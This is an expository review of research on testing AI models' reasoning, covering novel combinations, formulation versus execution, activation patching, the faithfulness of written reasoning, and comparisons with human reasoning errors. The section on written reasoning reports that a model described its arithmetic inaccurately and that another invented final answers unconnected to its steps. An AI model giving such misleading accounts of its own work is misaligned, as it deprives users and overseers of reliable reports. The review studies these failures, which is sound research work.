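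The models also had to read each position from a compact code, in which letters stand for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. A scattered board produces an unfamiliar string, so the models may have made some of the illegal moves because they misread the position, not because they didn't know the rules. More reasoning helped GPT-5, though the gain per token was relatively smaller on unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues tested Claude and Gemini only at their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger models have appeared since.

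### Actions that set two variables at once

A combination can also be new because someone intervenes in a system in two places. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, studied forward models, which predict what an action will cause, in artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables. Each variable's next value depends on the current values of a few others, plus noise. During training, each action set at most one variable, to a value between −1.5 and 1.5. The test included actions that set two variables at once.

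Madapathi compared ordinary networks, which predict the whole next state together, with a model that has a separate small network for each variable and learns which variables affect which. This model treats an action as an intervention in Pearl's sense. To predict the effect of setting two variables, it can replace their two mechanisms and run the rest as usual, even if its training data did not include that pair.

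A planner used each model to choose among six actions, rejecting any that the model predicted would push a chosen variable past a safety limit within three steps. The measure of failure was

- excess violations = (v − v₀) / (v₁ − v₀)

Here v is the planner's rate of unsafe choices, v₀ is the rate for a planner that knows the true mechanisms, and v₁ is the rate for one that assumes actions change nothing. Zero is therefore the best realistic result. The table gives averages over five systems with 10 variables each.

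| Forward model | One variable set | Two variables set |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Simple network (a VAE) | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| The same network, with correct handling of actions | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Small transformer | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The same transformer, with correct handling of actions | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Separate mechanisms for learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 |

"Correct handling" means that the planner uses the network to predict what would happen without the action, then overwrites the chosen variables with their new values. This removed much of the ordinary networks' disadvantage on two-variable actions, so much of their difficulty came from representing the action. The separate mechanisms still did best, with 0.18 against 0.28.

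The last row shows that separate mechanisms can also do harm. This version first converted the observations into learned variables, and an action on the third observed variable then changed the third learned variable, which might represent something else.

An earlier version of the study reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the unsafe actions used values from 1.6 to 2.5, outside the training range. When all values were inside the range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The original test measured how models handle extreme values and gave no evidence about how they handle new combinations.

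The new result comes from a favourable setting, where the model's design closely matches the artificial systems. The importance of causal structure may also depend on the task. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) trained 1,240 models on tasks with several agents. Given the same data, models without a causal graph usually performed as well as those with one. Randomness in the agents' actions during training mattered more, because it separated the effects of an action from the situations in which agents normally chose it.

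### When the input looks like a mistake

A person who reads that a runner covers 900 km in an hour will suspect a typing error. If a test asks how far the runner goes in three hours, the stated numbers give 2,700 km, but a language model that assumes the speed should have been 9 km per hour will answer 27 km. The tester would record a failure, even though 27 km might be a sensible reply to a careless writer. A half-tonne parcel with a volume of a tenth of a litre would also look like an error.

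This objection is weak against the tests on Othello-GPT, the chess network and the forward models, because those models were not trained to infer what a careless writer meant. It matters for general language models, but a tester can't assume that a model detected the absurdity. In the hardest comparison in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), every language model tested gave impossible sentences a higher probability than unlikely but possible ones at least half the time.

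A prompt can rule out the charitable reading by stating that the values are deliberate, that they may be physically impossible, and that the solver should apply the given rules literally. *Shades of Zero* (2025) gave people a similar instruction to read sentences strictly literally. The paper notes that it is unclear how to impose a literal reading on a model when the measurement is the probability it assigns to a sentence, since its training data are full of fiction and figures of speech. A tester who instead asks the model a question can include the instruction in the prompt.

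Even then, the model may not follow the instruction. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) reports how often models judged that an odd sentence made no sense, even in contexts where they also said the speaker would say it. When models answered without written reasoning, the rate for one kind of sentence ranged from zero for several models to 73% for Gemma 31B.

Testers can check for this in several ways:

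- Use the same instruction with ordinary values, to see whether the instruction itself lowers the score.
- Count refusals and requests for clarification separately from wrong answers.
- Look for answers that would be right for a more plausible value, such as 27 km for the runner.
- Ask the same question with neutral labels, such as "a is 900, b is 3, and c is a times b".

The last check uses the same numbers and multiplication in a setting that doesn't conflict with common sense. If a model answers 2,700 there but 27 for the runner, it can do the arithmetic, so the absurd setting is the more likely cause of its error.

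## Finding the step at which a solution fails

A wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed, because errors at different steps can produce the same number, as they did with the courier's parcel. A right answer can also follow flawed reasoning. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, one model attempted puzzles whose rule it had to infer from examples, and a second model judged only the written reasoning. In 38% of 480 evaluations, a right answer came with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer with sound reasoning.

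Comprehension checks, code prompts and GSM-Ranges each helped isolate one part of a solution. Other methods score the steps separately or examine the network's internals.

### Scoring formulation and execution separately

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, turned each GSM8K problem into four tasks. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

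| Task | Question | Correct answer | Main step tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour. How much does she earn in 50 minutes? | 10 | Formulation and execution |
| Calculation only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | Execution |
| Expression with numbers | Same as the original | 12 × (50/60) | Formulation |
| Expression with letters | Weng earns $x an hour. How much does she earn in y minutes? | x × (y/60) | Formulation |

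The researchers tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. They first told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning, then repeated the tasks with written reasoning. This table shows three of the models:

| Model | Expression with letters, no written reasoning | Gain from written reasoning: expression with letters | Gain: calculation only | Gain: original |
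|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 45.7% | 11.0 points | 64.8 points | 64.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.5% | 13.2 points | 60.5 points | 68.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 1.3 points | 58.2 points | 59.7 points |

Llama-3 8B gained 64.8 points on the calculations with written reasoning. Since no model can score above 100%, it had solved at most 35.2% of them without it. By the same arithmetic, the two Qwen models had solved at most 39.5% and 41.8%. All three models were therefore better at writing the expression than at computing it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that execution was the main limit when models answered directly, and that written reasoning helps mostly with execution.

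The result depends on how much calculation a problem needs. On SVAMP, whose word problems each need one operation, even the smallest models did well at calculation, often better than at formulation. The comparison on GSM8K also gives formulation an advantage, because a model can write an expression one symbol at a time, building on what it has already written, but has to produce the result of a long calculation almost at once.

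The task with letters is also an imperfect measure of formulation. With written reasoning, Llama-3 8B wrote the correct expression for 56.7% of problems but solved at least 64.8% of the original problems, so it solved some whose formula it did not write correctly in letters.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors may also explain why scores fall on changed problems such as those in GSM-Symbolic. This is plausible for models that answer directly, but not for Gemma 2 9B on questions with two added clauses, because nearly all the calculations it wrote out were correct.

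### Competition problems told as stories

Formulating a problem can become the main difficulty when it is harder to extract from the text. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote competition problems as stories about subjects such as drones and energy systems. GPT-5 solved 90% of the original AIME 2025 problems and 80% of the story versions. Its score fell to 66.7% when the stories also hid some of the conditions in small sub-problems.

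The researchers then had GPT-5 classify the errors three other models made on stories after solving the originals. About 80% were formulation errors. This selection makes such errors more likely, because a model that solved the original had already done the mathematics correctly.

Cao and colleagues also asked models to write only the mathematical problem contained in each story. They compared these formulations with the models' answers using three measures:

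- formulation accuracy: how often the formulation was correct
- necessity: how often the formulation was correct, among problems the model solved
- sufficiency: how often the model solved the problem, among those it formulated correctly

On the AIME 2025 stories, GPT-5 scored 73% on the first measure and 79% on each of the other two. At those rates, it would formulate about 73 of 100 problems correctly and solve about 58 of those. Those 58 would be 79% of all the problems it solved, so it would solve about 73 in total, including about 15 of the 27 it formulated wrongly.

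This weakens the claim by Cao and colleagues that a model needs a correct formulation to reach a correct answer. GPT-5 wrote the formulation and the solution in separate attempts, so it could have made a mistake in only one of them. The model that judged the formulations also made mistakes, though it agreed with human judges more than 90% of the time. A tester who asks a model for a formula after a wrong answer has the same problem, because the formula may differ from the one the model used.

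### Activation patching

Researchers with access to a model's internals can study the attempt itself. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. Activation patching copies some of these activations from one run into another:

1. Run the model on one problem and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second problem, but at one layer replace the activations with the saved ones.
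3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how the answer changes.

If the answer changes towards the first problem's answer, the copied activations contain information that the model uses. Repeating the copying at every layer shows where this information appears.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to simple problems that the models answered directly. In one pair, the first problem required 5 + 3 = 8 and the second 11 − 7 = 4. They copied activations from the first into the second at the last position in the text, just before the answer. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and the effect depended on which one they patched:

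| Layer patched | Answer that became more likely | What the copied activations contained |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | 11 + 7 = 18 | The operation, but not yet the numbers |
| 15–16 | 5 + 3 = 8 | The operation and the numbers |
| 18 | 5 + 3 = 8, almost certain | Everything needed for the answer |

The answer 18 is the most informative result because it is correct for neither problem. The model combined addition from the first problem with the numbers from the second, so it must represent the operation separately from the numbers. Cheng and colleagues call this process abstract-then-compute. Its order matches three of the steps of a solution: formulation, binding and execution.

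The operation could also come from a symbolic problem. When the researchers copied activations from a problem whose answer was x − y into one that required 5 + 3, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. Two Qwen models had the same sequence of stages in later layers. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of problems with two operations, so the researchers reported two-operation results only for the Qwen models.

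### Tracing the effect of an irrelevant clause

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) extended the method to longer problems and written reasoning. They patched the activations for the whole question in Llama-3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Some pairs of problems had the same numbers but differed by one operation, and others had the same operations but different numbers.

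For the pairs that differed in an operation, patching had its full effect before layer 22 but only about a fifth of that effect by layer 36. By then the model had taken the operations from the question, so changing the question's activations made little difference. For the pairs that differed in numbers, the effect fell sharply at layer 40. The model therefore determined the operations before it inserted the numbers.

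Qu and Gomes then used these stages to investigate irrelevant clauses like the one about the small kiwis. The model solved 95% of ordinary problems, 90% of those with a harmless extra clause containing a number, and 78% of those with a distracting clause. For problems that the model solved with the harmless clause but failed with the distracting one, they copied activations from the first version into the second. Copying at layers up to 22 restored the model's confidence in the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. The distracting clause therefore interfered while the model was choosing its operations, which is a failure of formulation.

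They also found 297 attention heads involved in this stage. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. Switching off these 297 heads made the model fail nearly all the problems it had solved. Two annotators, who did not know which heads were off, judged 91% of a sample of these failures to be errors in choosing operations. For the rare failures after switching off random heads, the figure was 10%.

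In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, so it needs 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With random heads turned off, the model chose the right operations but made an error in execution, answering 5,570. With the planning heads turned off, it never multiplied by the 42 miles and answered 398.

Doubling the output of the heads that resisted the distraction corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for random heads and 33% for the heads that favoured the distraction. Disturbing a network can by itself fix some wrong answers, so a repair is good evidence of a cause only if it works much better than a random change.

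### Answers that flip after a change of name or number format

*Fragile Reasoning* (April 2026) studied 677 problem pairs, using patching to investigate changes that don't affect the mathematics. It changed the names in 341 GSM8K problems and the number formats in 336, for example by writing "60%" as "60 percent". An answer "flipped" if the model solved the original problem but failed the changed version.

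The researchers also converted each layer's activations into a provisional prediction of the next token. They recorded the first layer at which the predictions for the two versions differed.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number formats | First differing layer, flipped pairs | First differing layer, other pairs | Flips corrected by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 9.1 | 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
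| Llama-3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 13.0 | 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

A flip rate measures how often a trivial edit changed a model's answer from right to wrong. It differs from an accuracy gap because it leaves out problems that the model failed originally and solved after the change.

In all three models, the runs diverged earlier when the answer flipped. Patching a particular layer could usually correct Llama's answer, so *Fragile Reasoning* calls its failures localised. It calls Mistral's failures distributed and Qwen's entangled, because patching hardly ever corrected them. Qwen's failures also depended more on the parts of each layer that process one position at a time than on the attention heads.

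These categories were meant to predict which failures are easier to repair. Adding a correction to the activations fixed 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. These rates fit the prediction, but each category contains only one model, so some other difference between the models could explain them.

The experiment also shows where in the network a failure occurs, but not which step of the solution fails. The edits changed only the text, so the failure must begin when the model reads it, but a misread number format could still lead the model to choose the wrong operation. Finding the step that fails would require pairs like those of Qu and Gomes, in which only the operations or only the numbers differ.

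### The Novel Operator Test

A model can also complete every step correctly and then state the wrong answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) reports such cases from the Novel Operator Test. The test uses logical operators, which combine two true-or-false values into one. The prompt defines each operator with a table of its results, and the model must evaluate a chain such as ((A BLIF B) BLIF C) BLIF D.

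Four of the nine operators are the familiar AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN. Four have invented names and less common rules. For example, BLIF gives True only when the first value is True and the second is False. The ninth, ZENT, has an invented name but the same rule as XOR, which gives True when exactly one of the two values is True. Comparing XOR with ZENT tests the effect of changing only the name, which is a value change.

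In chains of five operations, none of the five models did significantly worse on ZENT than on XOR. In chains of eight or nine operations, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 28 points lower on the less common rules than on the familiar operators. It still scored at least 92% on ZENT, so the difficulty came from the rules rather than the unfamiliar names. Many of these errors may come from answering without working through the chain, since Llama's wrong answers on one of the operators in the longer chains averaged only two tokens.

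Claude Sonnet 4 failed differently, making 31 errors on 450 chains of seven operations. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last step gave True, but the model then answered False. These are reporting failures, because the correct result was already in the text. When the researchers showed each piece of working to Claude in a new conversation and asked what the last step had produced, it gave the right value all 31 times, and GPT-4o did so 30 times.

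Unfamiliar rules did not cause the errors, since eight involved the ordinary IF-THEN and ten involved ZENT, which has the same rule as XOR. The cause is still unclear. Claude made almost no such errors on chains of eight or more operations, and only 46% of the 31 errors recurred when the researchers reran the same problems at the least random setting.

Another prompt made Claude look up each step in the table and then fill in a line marked "Final answer". On a new set of 300 problems, this reduced the errors from 34 to zero. Claude's lookups had already been correct in the 34 failures, so the "Final answer" line may have helped more than the lookups.

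A tester can also cause reporting failures by accident. With a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR and 44% on ZENT, because it wrote longer solutions for the unfamiliar name and reached the limit before finishing. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, its score on ZENT rose to 100%. A tester who didn't check for unfinished answers would have mistaken the 44% score for a failure to generalise.

### Written reasoning as evidence

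Claude's 31 errors were easy to classify because a program could check every written step. But written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

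A written mistake may also have no effect on the answer. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A tester who looked for the first written mistake would blame a step that did not affect the result.

Resampling can test whether a written step mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a solution off after each step and had the model continue from each point 50 times. If the share of continuations that reach the original answer changes sharply after a step, that step influenced the answer. In one solution, two similar sentences suggested checking for an error. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

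In wrong solutions by the small model Qwen3 1.7B, the statement of the final answer was the step that most often had a large effect. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often makes up an answer at the end instead of deriving it from the earlier steps. Language models that judged the steps only by reading them missed many of the important ones.

Despite these findings, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that rejecting written reasoning altogether goes too far, partly because a model's measured faithfulness to its written reasoning can be much higher when researchers sample more of its solutions. A tester can still use the text to guess where an error occurred, then check that guess by changing the problem or resampling the solution.

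### Diagnosing one wrong answer

The courier's parcel shows how these methods fit together. In the prompt, the price is 4 plus 2 per kilogram, and the total doubles if the volume exceeds 100 litres. The parcel weighs 30 kg and its volume is 120 litres. The model answers 64 instead of 128, and a failure at any of the five steps could explain the error.

| Step | How it could lead to 64 | Follow-up test | Result that points to this step |
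|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The model takes 120 litres as 12 | Ask for the weight and volume stated in the problem | "12 litres" |
| Formulation | It leaves out the doubling rule | Ask for a formula for any weight w and volume v | 4 + 2w, with no mention of volume |
| Binding | It uses 30 as the volume as well as the weight | Supply the correct formula and ask which values belong in it | v = 30 |
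| Execution | It judges that 120 is not greater than 100 | Ask for the value of "2 × (4 + 2 × 30) if 120 > 100, otherwise 4 + 2 × 30" | 64 |
| Reporting | It works out 128 but states the subtotal | Show its working in a new conversation and ask for the last value calculated | 128 |

Each follow-up is a new attempt, so the model may succeed at a step that it got wrong before. GPT-5's correct answers to stories it had formulated wrongly are a warning about this. The tester should therefore repeat the original question and add help for one step at a time. This resembles patching, except that the tester supplies the missing information as text. Here are some invented results:

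| Help added to the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| The weight and volume, repeated | 8 |
| The formula as well | 18 |
| The formula with the values filled in | 19 |

Repeating the weight and volume hardly helped, so misreading was probably not the main problem. Giving the model the formula raised the score from 8 to 18, which suggests that the main problem was working out the formula. The model still had to insert the values, calculate the price and report it, so the higher score shows that it could usually manage those steps.

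Extra text can affect the score by itself, as the harmless clauses did in the experiment by Qu and Gomes. The tester should therefore also try an unrelated sentence about as long as the formula. If this sentence also raised the score to 18, the formula's content would not explain the improvement.

The seven correct answers without help suggest that the model could sometimes formulate the doubling rule, but not reliably. A tester who asked only once would have recorded either a complete success or a complete failure on the new structure.

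## People tested on the same kinds of change

Psychologists have tested since the 1960s whether irrelevant details change people's answers, and they often do. So either people don't reason much, or a system can reason and still be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. The second possibility contradicts the common argument that a system is not reasoning if such details change its answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues relied on this argument when they wrote that anyone who understands a question should solve every version of it.

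### Wason's cards and believable arguments

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D, but many also choose 3, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its back. Fewer than 10% of the people in Wason's study answered correctly. Training helps, but *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians scored below 50%.

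In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers in a bar, checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The magazine Nautilus reports that 75% solved this version. If the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", the answer is beer and 16, which correspond to D and 7.

If the two versions have the same structure, this is a value change with an accuracy gap of about 65 points. But the structure may differ slightly, because in Wason's version people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the bar version they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. Some researchers also argue that people don't use "if" as formal logic defines it.

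A realistic story doesn't always help. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes a version of the Wason selection task about British postage, which was cheaper for unsealed envelopes. The story helped British participants, but Griggs and Cox could not repeat the result with Americans. Perhaps a story helps only when it reminds people of an answer they already know. GPT-4 similarly did better in number bases that are common in computing than in base 9.

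People's beliefs also affect how they judge arguments. Here is an invalid one:

- All students read.
- Some people who read are professors.
- Therefore some students are professors.

Most people can see that the conclusion does not follow. If "are professors" is replaced with "also write essays", many people accept the argument. It has the same structure and is still invalid, because the readers who write essays might not include any students. In one experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

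Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of both tasks to people and to language models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. People and models judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. On Wason's task, people as a group did not do significantly better than chance, and the models generally did better than people. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones.

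Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or learned to favour believable statements because most of that text is believable. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Everyday scenarios with one word changed

Wason's task and formal arguments are unusual problems, so people might reason more consistently about ordinary events. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this with 433 short scenarios about heating, pushing, spilling and turning around. Some had a blank for the outcome and others for part of the cause. The researchers gave 142 people 55 scenarios each and asked them to choose the more likely of two ways to fill the blank. They also tested 46 language models.

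The table shows how often people chose the expected answer.

| Scenario | Expected answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | warmer | 85% |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | colder | 31% |
| The soup is on the … Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | 95% |
| Ali is behind the wagon. Ali pushes on the wagon. The wagon … | moves | 100% |
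| Ali is in the wagon. Ali pushes on the wagon. The wagon … | doesn't move | 25% |

Only about 18 people saw each scenario, so the individual percentages are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Moving the soup to the table changes a value but not the mechanism, since a stove heats only what is on it. Most people seemed to miss that the mechanism no longer applied to the soup, even though they did well when they had to work out where the soup was.

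People averaged 71% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 61%, but its results resembled people's more closely than any other model's. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. For example, both Gemma and people did worse on compass directions with a nearby painting than with a distant city.

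A follow-up used six scenarios and changed only the object in each, which should not affect the answer. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1% said it would. People were also twice as likely to think the table would get wet when an empty teapot was knocked over as when an empty jar was.

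### Inattention or a different reading of the question

Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group to check whether people had made these mistakes because they weren't paying attention. They later repeated the questions that each person had got wrong. (The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.) People's accuracy on the first and second attempts had a correlation of 0.60. A person who got a question wrong the first time was more likely to get it wrong the second time, by a factor of 3.84 in their analysis. People then explained their answers in writing, and some defended their mistakes.

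The retest is good evidence against random guessing, but the factor of 3.84 is hard to interpret. It compares questions people first got wrong with questions they first got right, yet the paper describes repeating only the questions they got wrong.

People might also answer consistently because they read a question differently from the researchers. The instructions asked for the most likely word, and a story that mentions a stove suggests that the stove matters. People usually heat stew on a stove, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to do so. Readers are less likely to assume this about a cup of coffee, which might explain part of the difference between coffee and stew.

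Some of the expected answers are also doubtful. If Ali throws a bowling ball, the expected answer is that it stays close to him, but only 10% of people agreed. In another scenario, a painting on Ali's left is moved further left, and the listed answer is that it is now on his right. This looks like a mistake, and 70% of people sensibly chose "left". Such items lower the human average, but most of the answer key must be reasonable, since DeepSeek-R1 agreed with 90% of it.

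The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 also mixes ability with effort. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning before answering, and wrote more on the scenarios that people found harder. The researchers measured the open models' preferences between the two answers directly, without written reasoning. The comparison would be fairer if people also had to write out their reasoning before choosing.

### Attention heads that respond to content or structure

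Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the open models for the source of the human-like answers. They studied attention heads, which the paper calls "neurons". For each scenario, they wrote six variants. Three changed a relation and therefore the right answer, for example by replacing "North" with "South". The other three changed only an object, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain".

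They used activation patching to find out which kind of change each head responded to. This meant copying the head's activations from a variant into the original scenario and calculating

- effect = D before the copying − D after it

D is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A head is content-sensitive if changing the object has the larger average effect, and structure-sensitive if changing the relation does. To save computing time, the researchers estimated these effects from each head's direct contribution to the answer.

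The models had both kinds of head. In Gemma 4 12B, the activations of the content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than those of the structure-sensitive heads. The researchers also switched off growing numbers of heads:

- Without the most content-sensitive heads, Gemma's answers quickly became less like people's. Its correlation with human accuracy was about 0.2 lower than when the researchers switched off random heads.
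- Switching off the structure-sensitive heads did no more damage to the correlation than switching off random ones.

Across 15 models the pattern was the same, with a difference of about 0.12 between content-sensitive and random heads.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and language models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning: the whole situation, including its irrelevant details, calls up stored knowledge that suggests an answer. For example, "Chicago" brings to mind a map, on which north stays where it is when someone turns around, while a painting brings to mind a room, where people rarely think in compass directions. They argue that this is usually sensible, because the details of everyday problems often matter.

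The experiments on attention heads support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may disrupt everything that later layers do, and the random heads used for comparison were not matched for layer. Switching off the content-sensitive heads lowered the models' accuracy more than switching off random ones, which is as consistent with general damage as with the loss of a specifically human-like mechanism.

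The follow-up's method also partly determines its result. Coffee and stew differ only in content, so a head that ignored content could not predict the difference in people's answers about them. The researchers could not examine the participants' brains, and two systems can make similar mistakes for different reasons, so the evidence about mechanisms applies directly only to the models.

### Competence and performance

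People might instead have a sound abstract understanding that they apply unevenly. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can work out, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion with limited time, memory and attention. Studdiford and Lupyan trace this interpretation to Firestone's 2020 work on people and Hu and Frank's 2024 work on language models.

Studdiford and Lupyan describe earlier research by Lupyan in which people could state the rule for telling odd from even numbers, but often mistook a number like 798 for odd. Some who judged it correctly still said that it was "less even" than 400. The rule depends only on the last digit, but the other digits affected people's answers. If a language model made the same mistakes, a tester might conclude that it had never learned the rule.

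Studdiford and Lupyan reply that the errors in their study were too consistent to dismiss as slips. But limits on performance can also cause consistent errors. Sums with a lot of carrying reliably lead to more mistakes, even among people who know how to add. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract causal structure, and that someone who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the mistake. Similarly, people who fail Wason's task reportedly tend to accept the logical answer once someone explains it.

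A study of visual puzzles suggests that people can reach wrong answers by a definite method. In ARC, a solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), Gemini models wrote 93,855 candidate programs to explain people's wrong answers, and 8,246 different programs passed the checks. Someone who followed such a program chose the wrong rule but applied it correctly, so the failure was in formulating the rule. But the evidence is indirect, because a program can reproduce an answer that a person reached in another way.

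The competence reading is useful only if it makes predictions. Otherwise its defenders could blame any failure, by a person or a model, on performance. They should name a limit in advance, such as time or memory, and then show that removing it improves the answers. GPT-4 passed a test of this kind when worked examples greatly improved its addition in base 9. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar with simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. The model Chinchilla relied heavily on real-world knowledge at first, but its accuracy was near-perfect after a few examples.

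The evidence on whether more time helps people is mixed. People who took longer on Wason's task did better, but the difference was clear only with realistic rules. They had also chosen to spend longer, so they may have been more careful or more able. Randomly giving some people more time would be a better test.

### Sports scenarios with new variables

The soup and the cards test whether people apply a familiar mechanism consistently. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) studies what people do when a situation contains variables they did not expect. Its short scenarios are about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In one, Peyton loses three tug-of-war matches in a row, each time with a different partner. People estimated how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried in a particular match, and who would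 win the next one.

Each of the three experiments left more for people to work out:

| Experiment | What people read | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the variables and how they affect one another | 78 |
| 2 | The main variables, without the details of how they combine | 80 |
| 3 | The same, plus a new detail written by another participant | 20 |

The new details included an energy drink and a pulled shoulder muscle. Each adds a variable and a mechanism, so the third experiment contains a structure change. Nobody told the judges how much weaker an injured athlete would be.

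Wong and colleagues propose that people deal with such situations by building a small mental model for the occasion, which includes only what seems relevant. They wrote a computer version of this idea, which combines a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a probabilistic program. This is a program that includes random choices, such as how strong each athlete is. The system works in four steps:

1. Llama translates the match results and the questions into code.
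2. It writes down relevant background knowledge and lists which variables depend on which.
3. It turns this description into a program that can simulate the matches.
4. The computer runs the program many times, keeps only the runs in which the reported results occur, and reads the answers from those runs.

Peyton would be weak in most of the runs that the computer kept, because a strong athlete would rarely lose with three different partners. For the pulled muscle, one of the generated programs used a rule equivalent to

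- pull = strength × effort × injury

where injury is 0.7 after a pulled muscle and 1 otherwise. An athlete with a strength of 60 who makes 50% effort would pull with a force of 30 before the injury and 21 after it. The program applies this to every later match, so a single new fact changes several answers in a consistent way.

The researchers compared the average and spread of people's judgments with those of the system's judgments. In all three experiments, the system generally matched people about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. The researchers then asked Llama to answer the questions without a program, either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

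The system with programs usually resembled people more than Llama alone did, and its advantage was largest in the third experiment. This advantage was also larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, which has appeared in published experiments that may be in Llama's training data. There was little difference for biathlon. Llama alone seemed to give too much weight to surprising results. After a single unexpected loss, it sometimes judged the usual winner to be the weaker athlete, while people gave more weight to the earlier results.

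The system had one advantage in the comparison, because its prompts included worked examples from other sports, with programs, whereas Llama alone received only the instructions and the scenario. In the third experiment, which had only nine scenarios, the system struggled with events that affect later matches until the researchers supplied code for handling the order of events. Wong and colleagues did not test any leading reasoning models, which they expect to do better both alone and as part of the system.

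Matching people closely is also different from being accurate. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, the most accurate models were less like people because they avoided common human mistakes. A model from late 2026 might likewise match people's sports judgments less closely because it reasons better.

The two studies gave people different tasks and measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about people. Wong and colleagues made participants think about each scenario for at least 15 seconds, and in the first experiment people typically spent more than two minutes answering the eight questions about it. Studdiford and Lupyan asked people to choose quickly between two answers, which gave them less reason to build a careful mental model.

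Wong and colleagues also combined the judgments of many people, which can hide inconsistency. If one person overestimates Peyton's strength and another underestimates it, their average may be sensible even though neither reasoned well. Studdiford and Lupyan retested the same individuals and found that they repeated their mistakes. People may therefore be able to build a structured model of a new situation but not always do so when a question looks familiar and its answer seems obvious.
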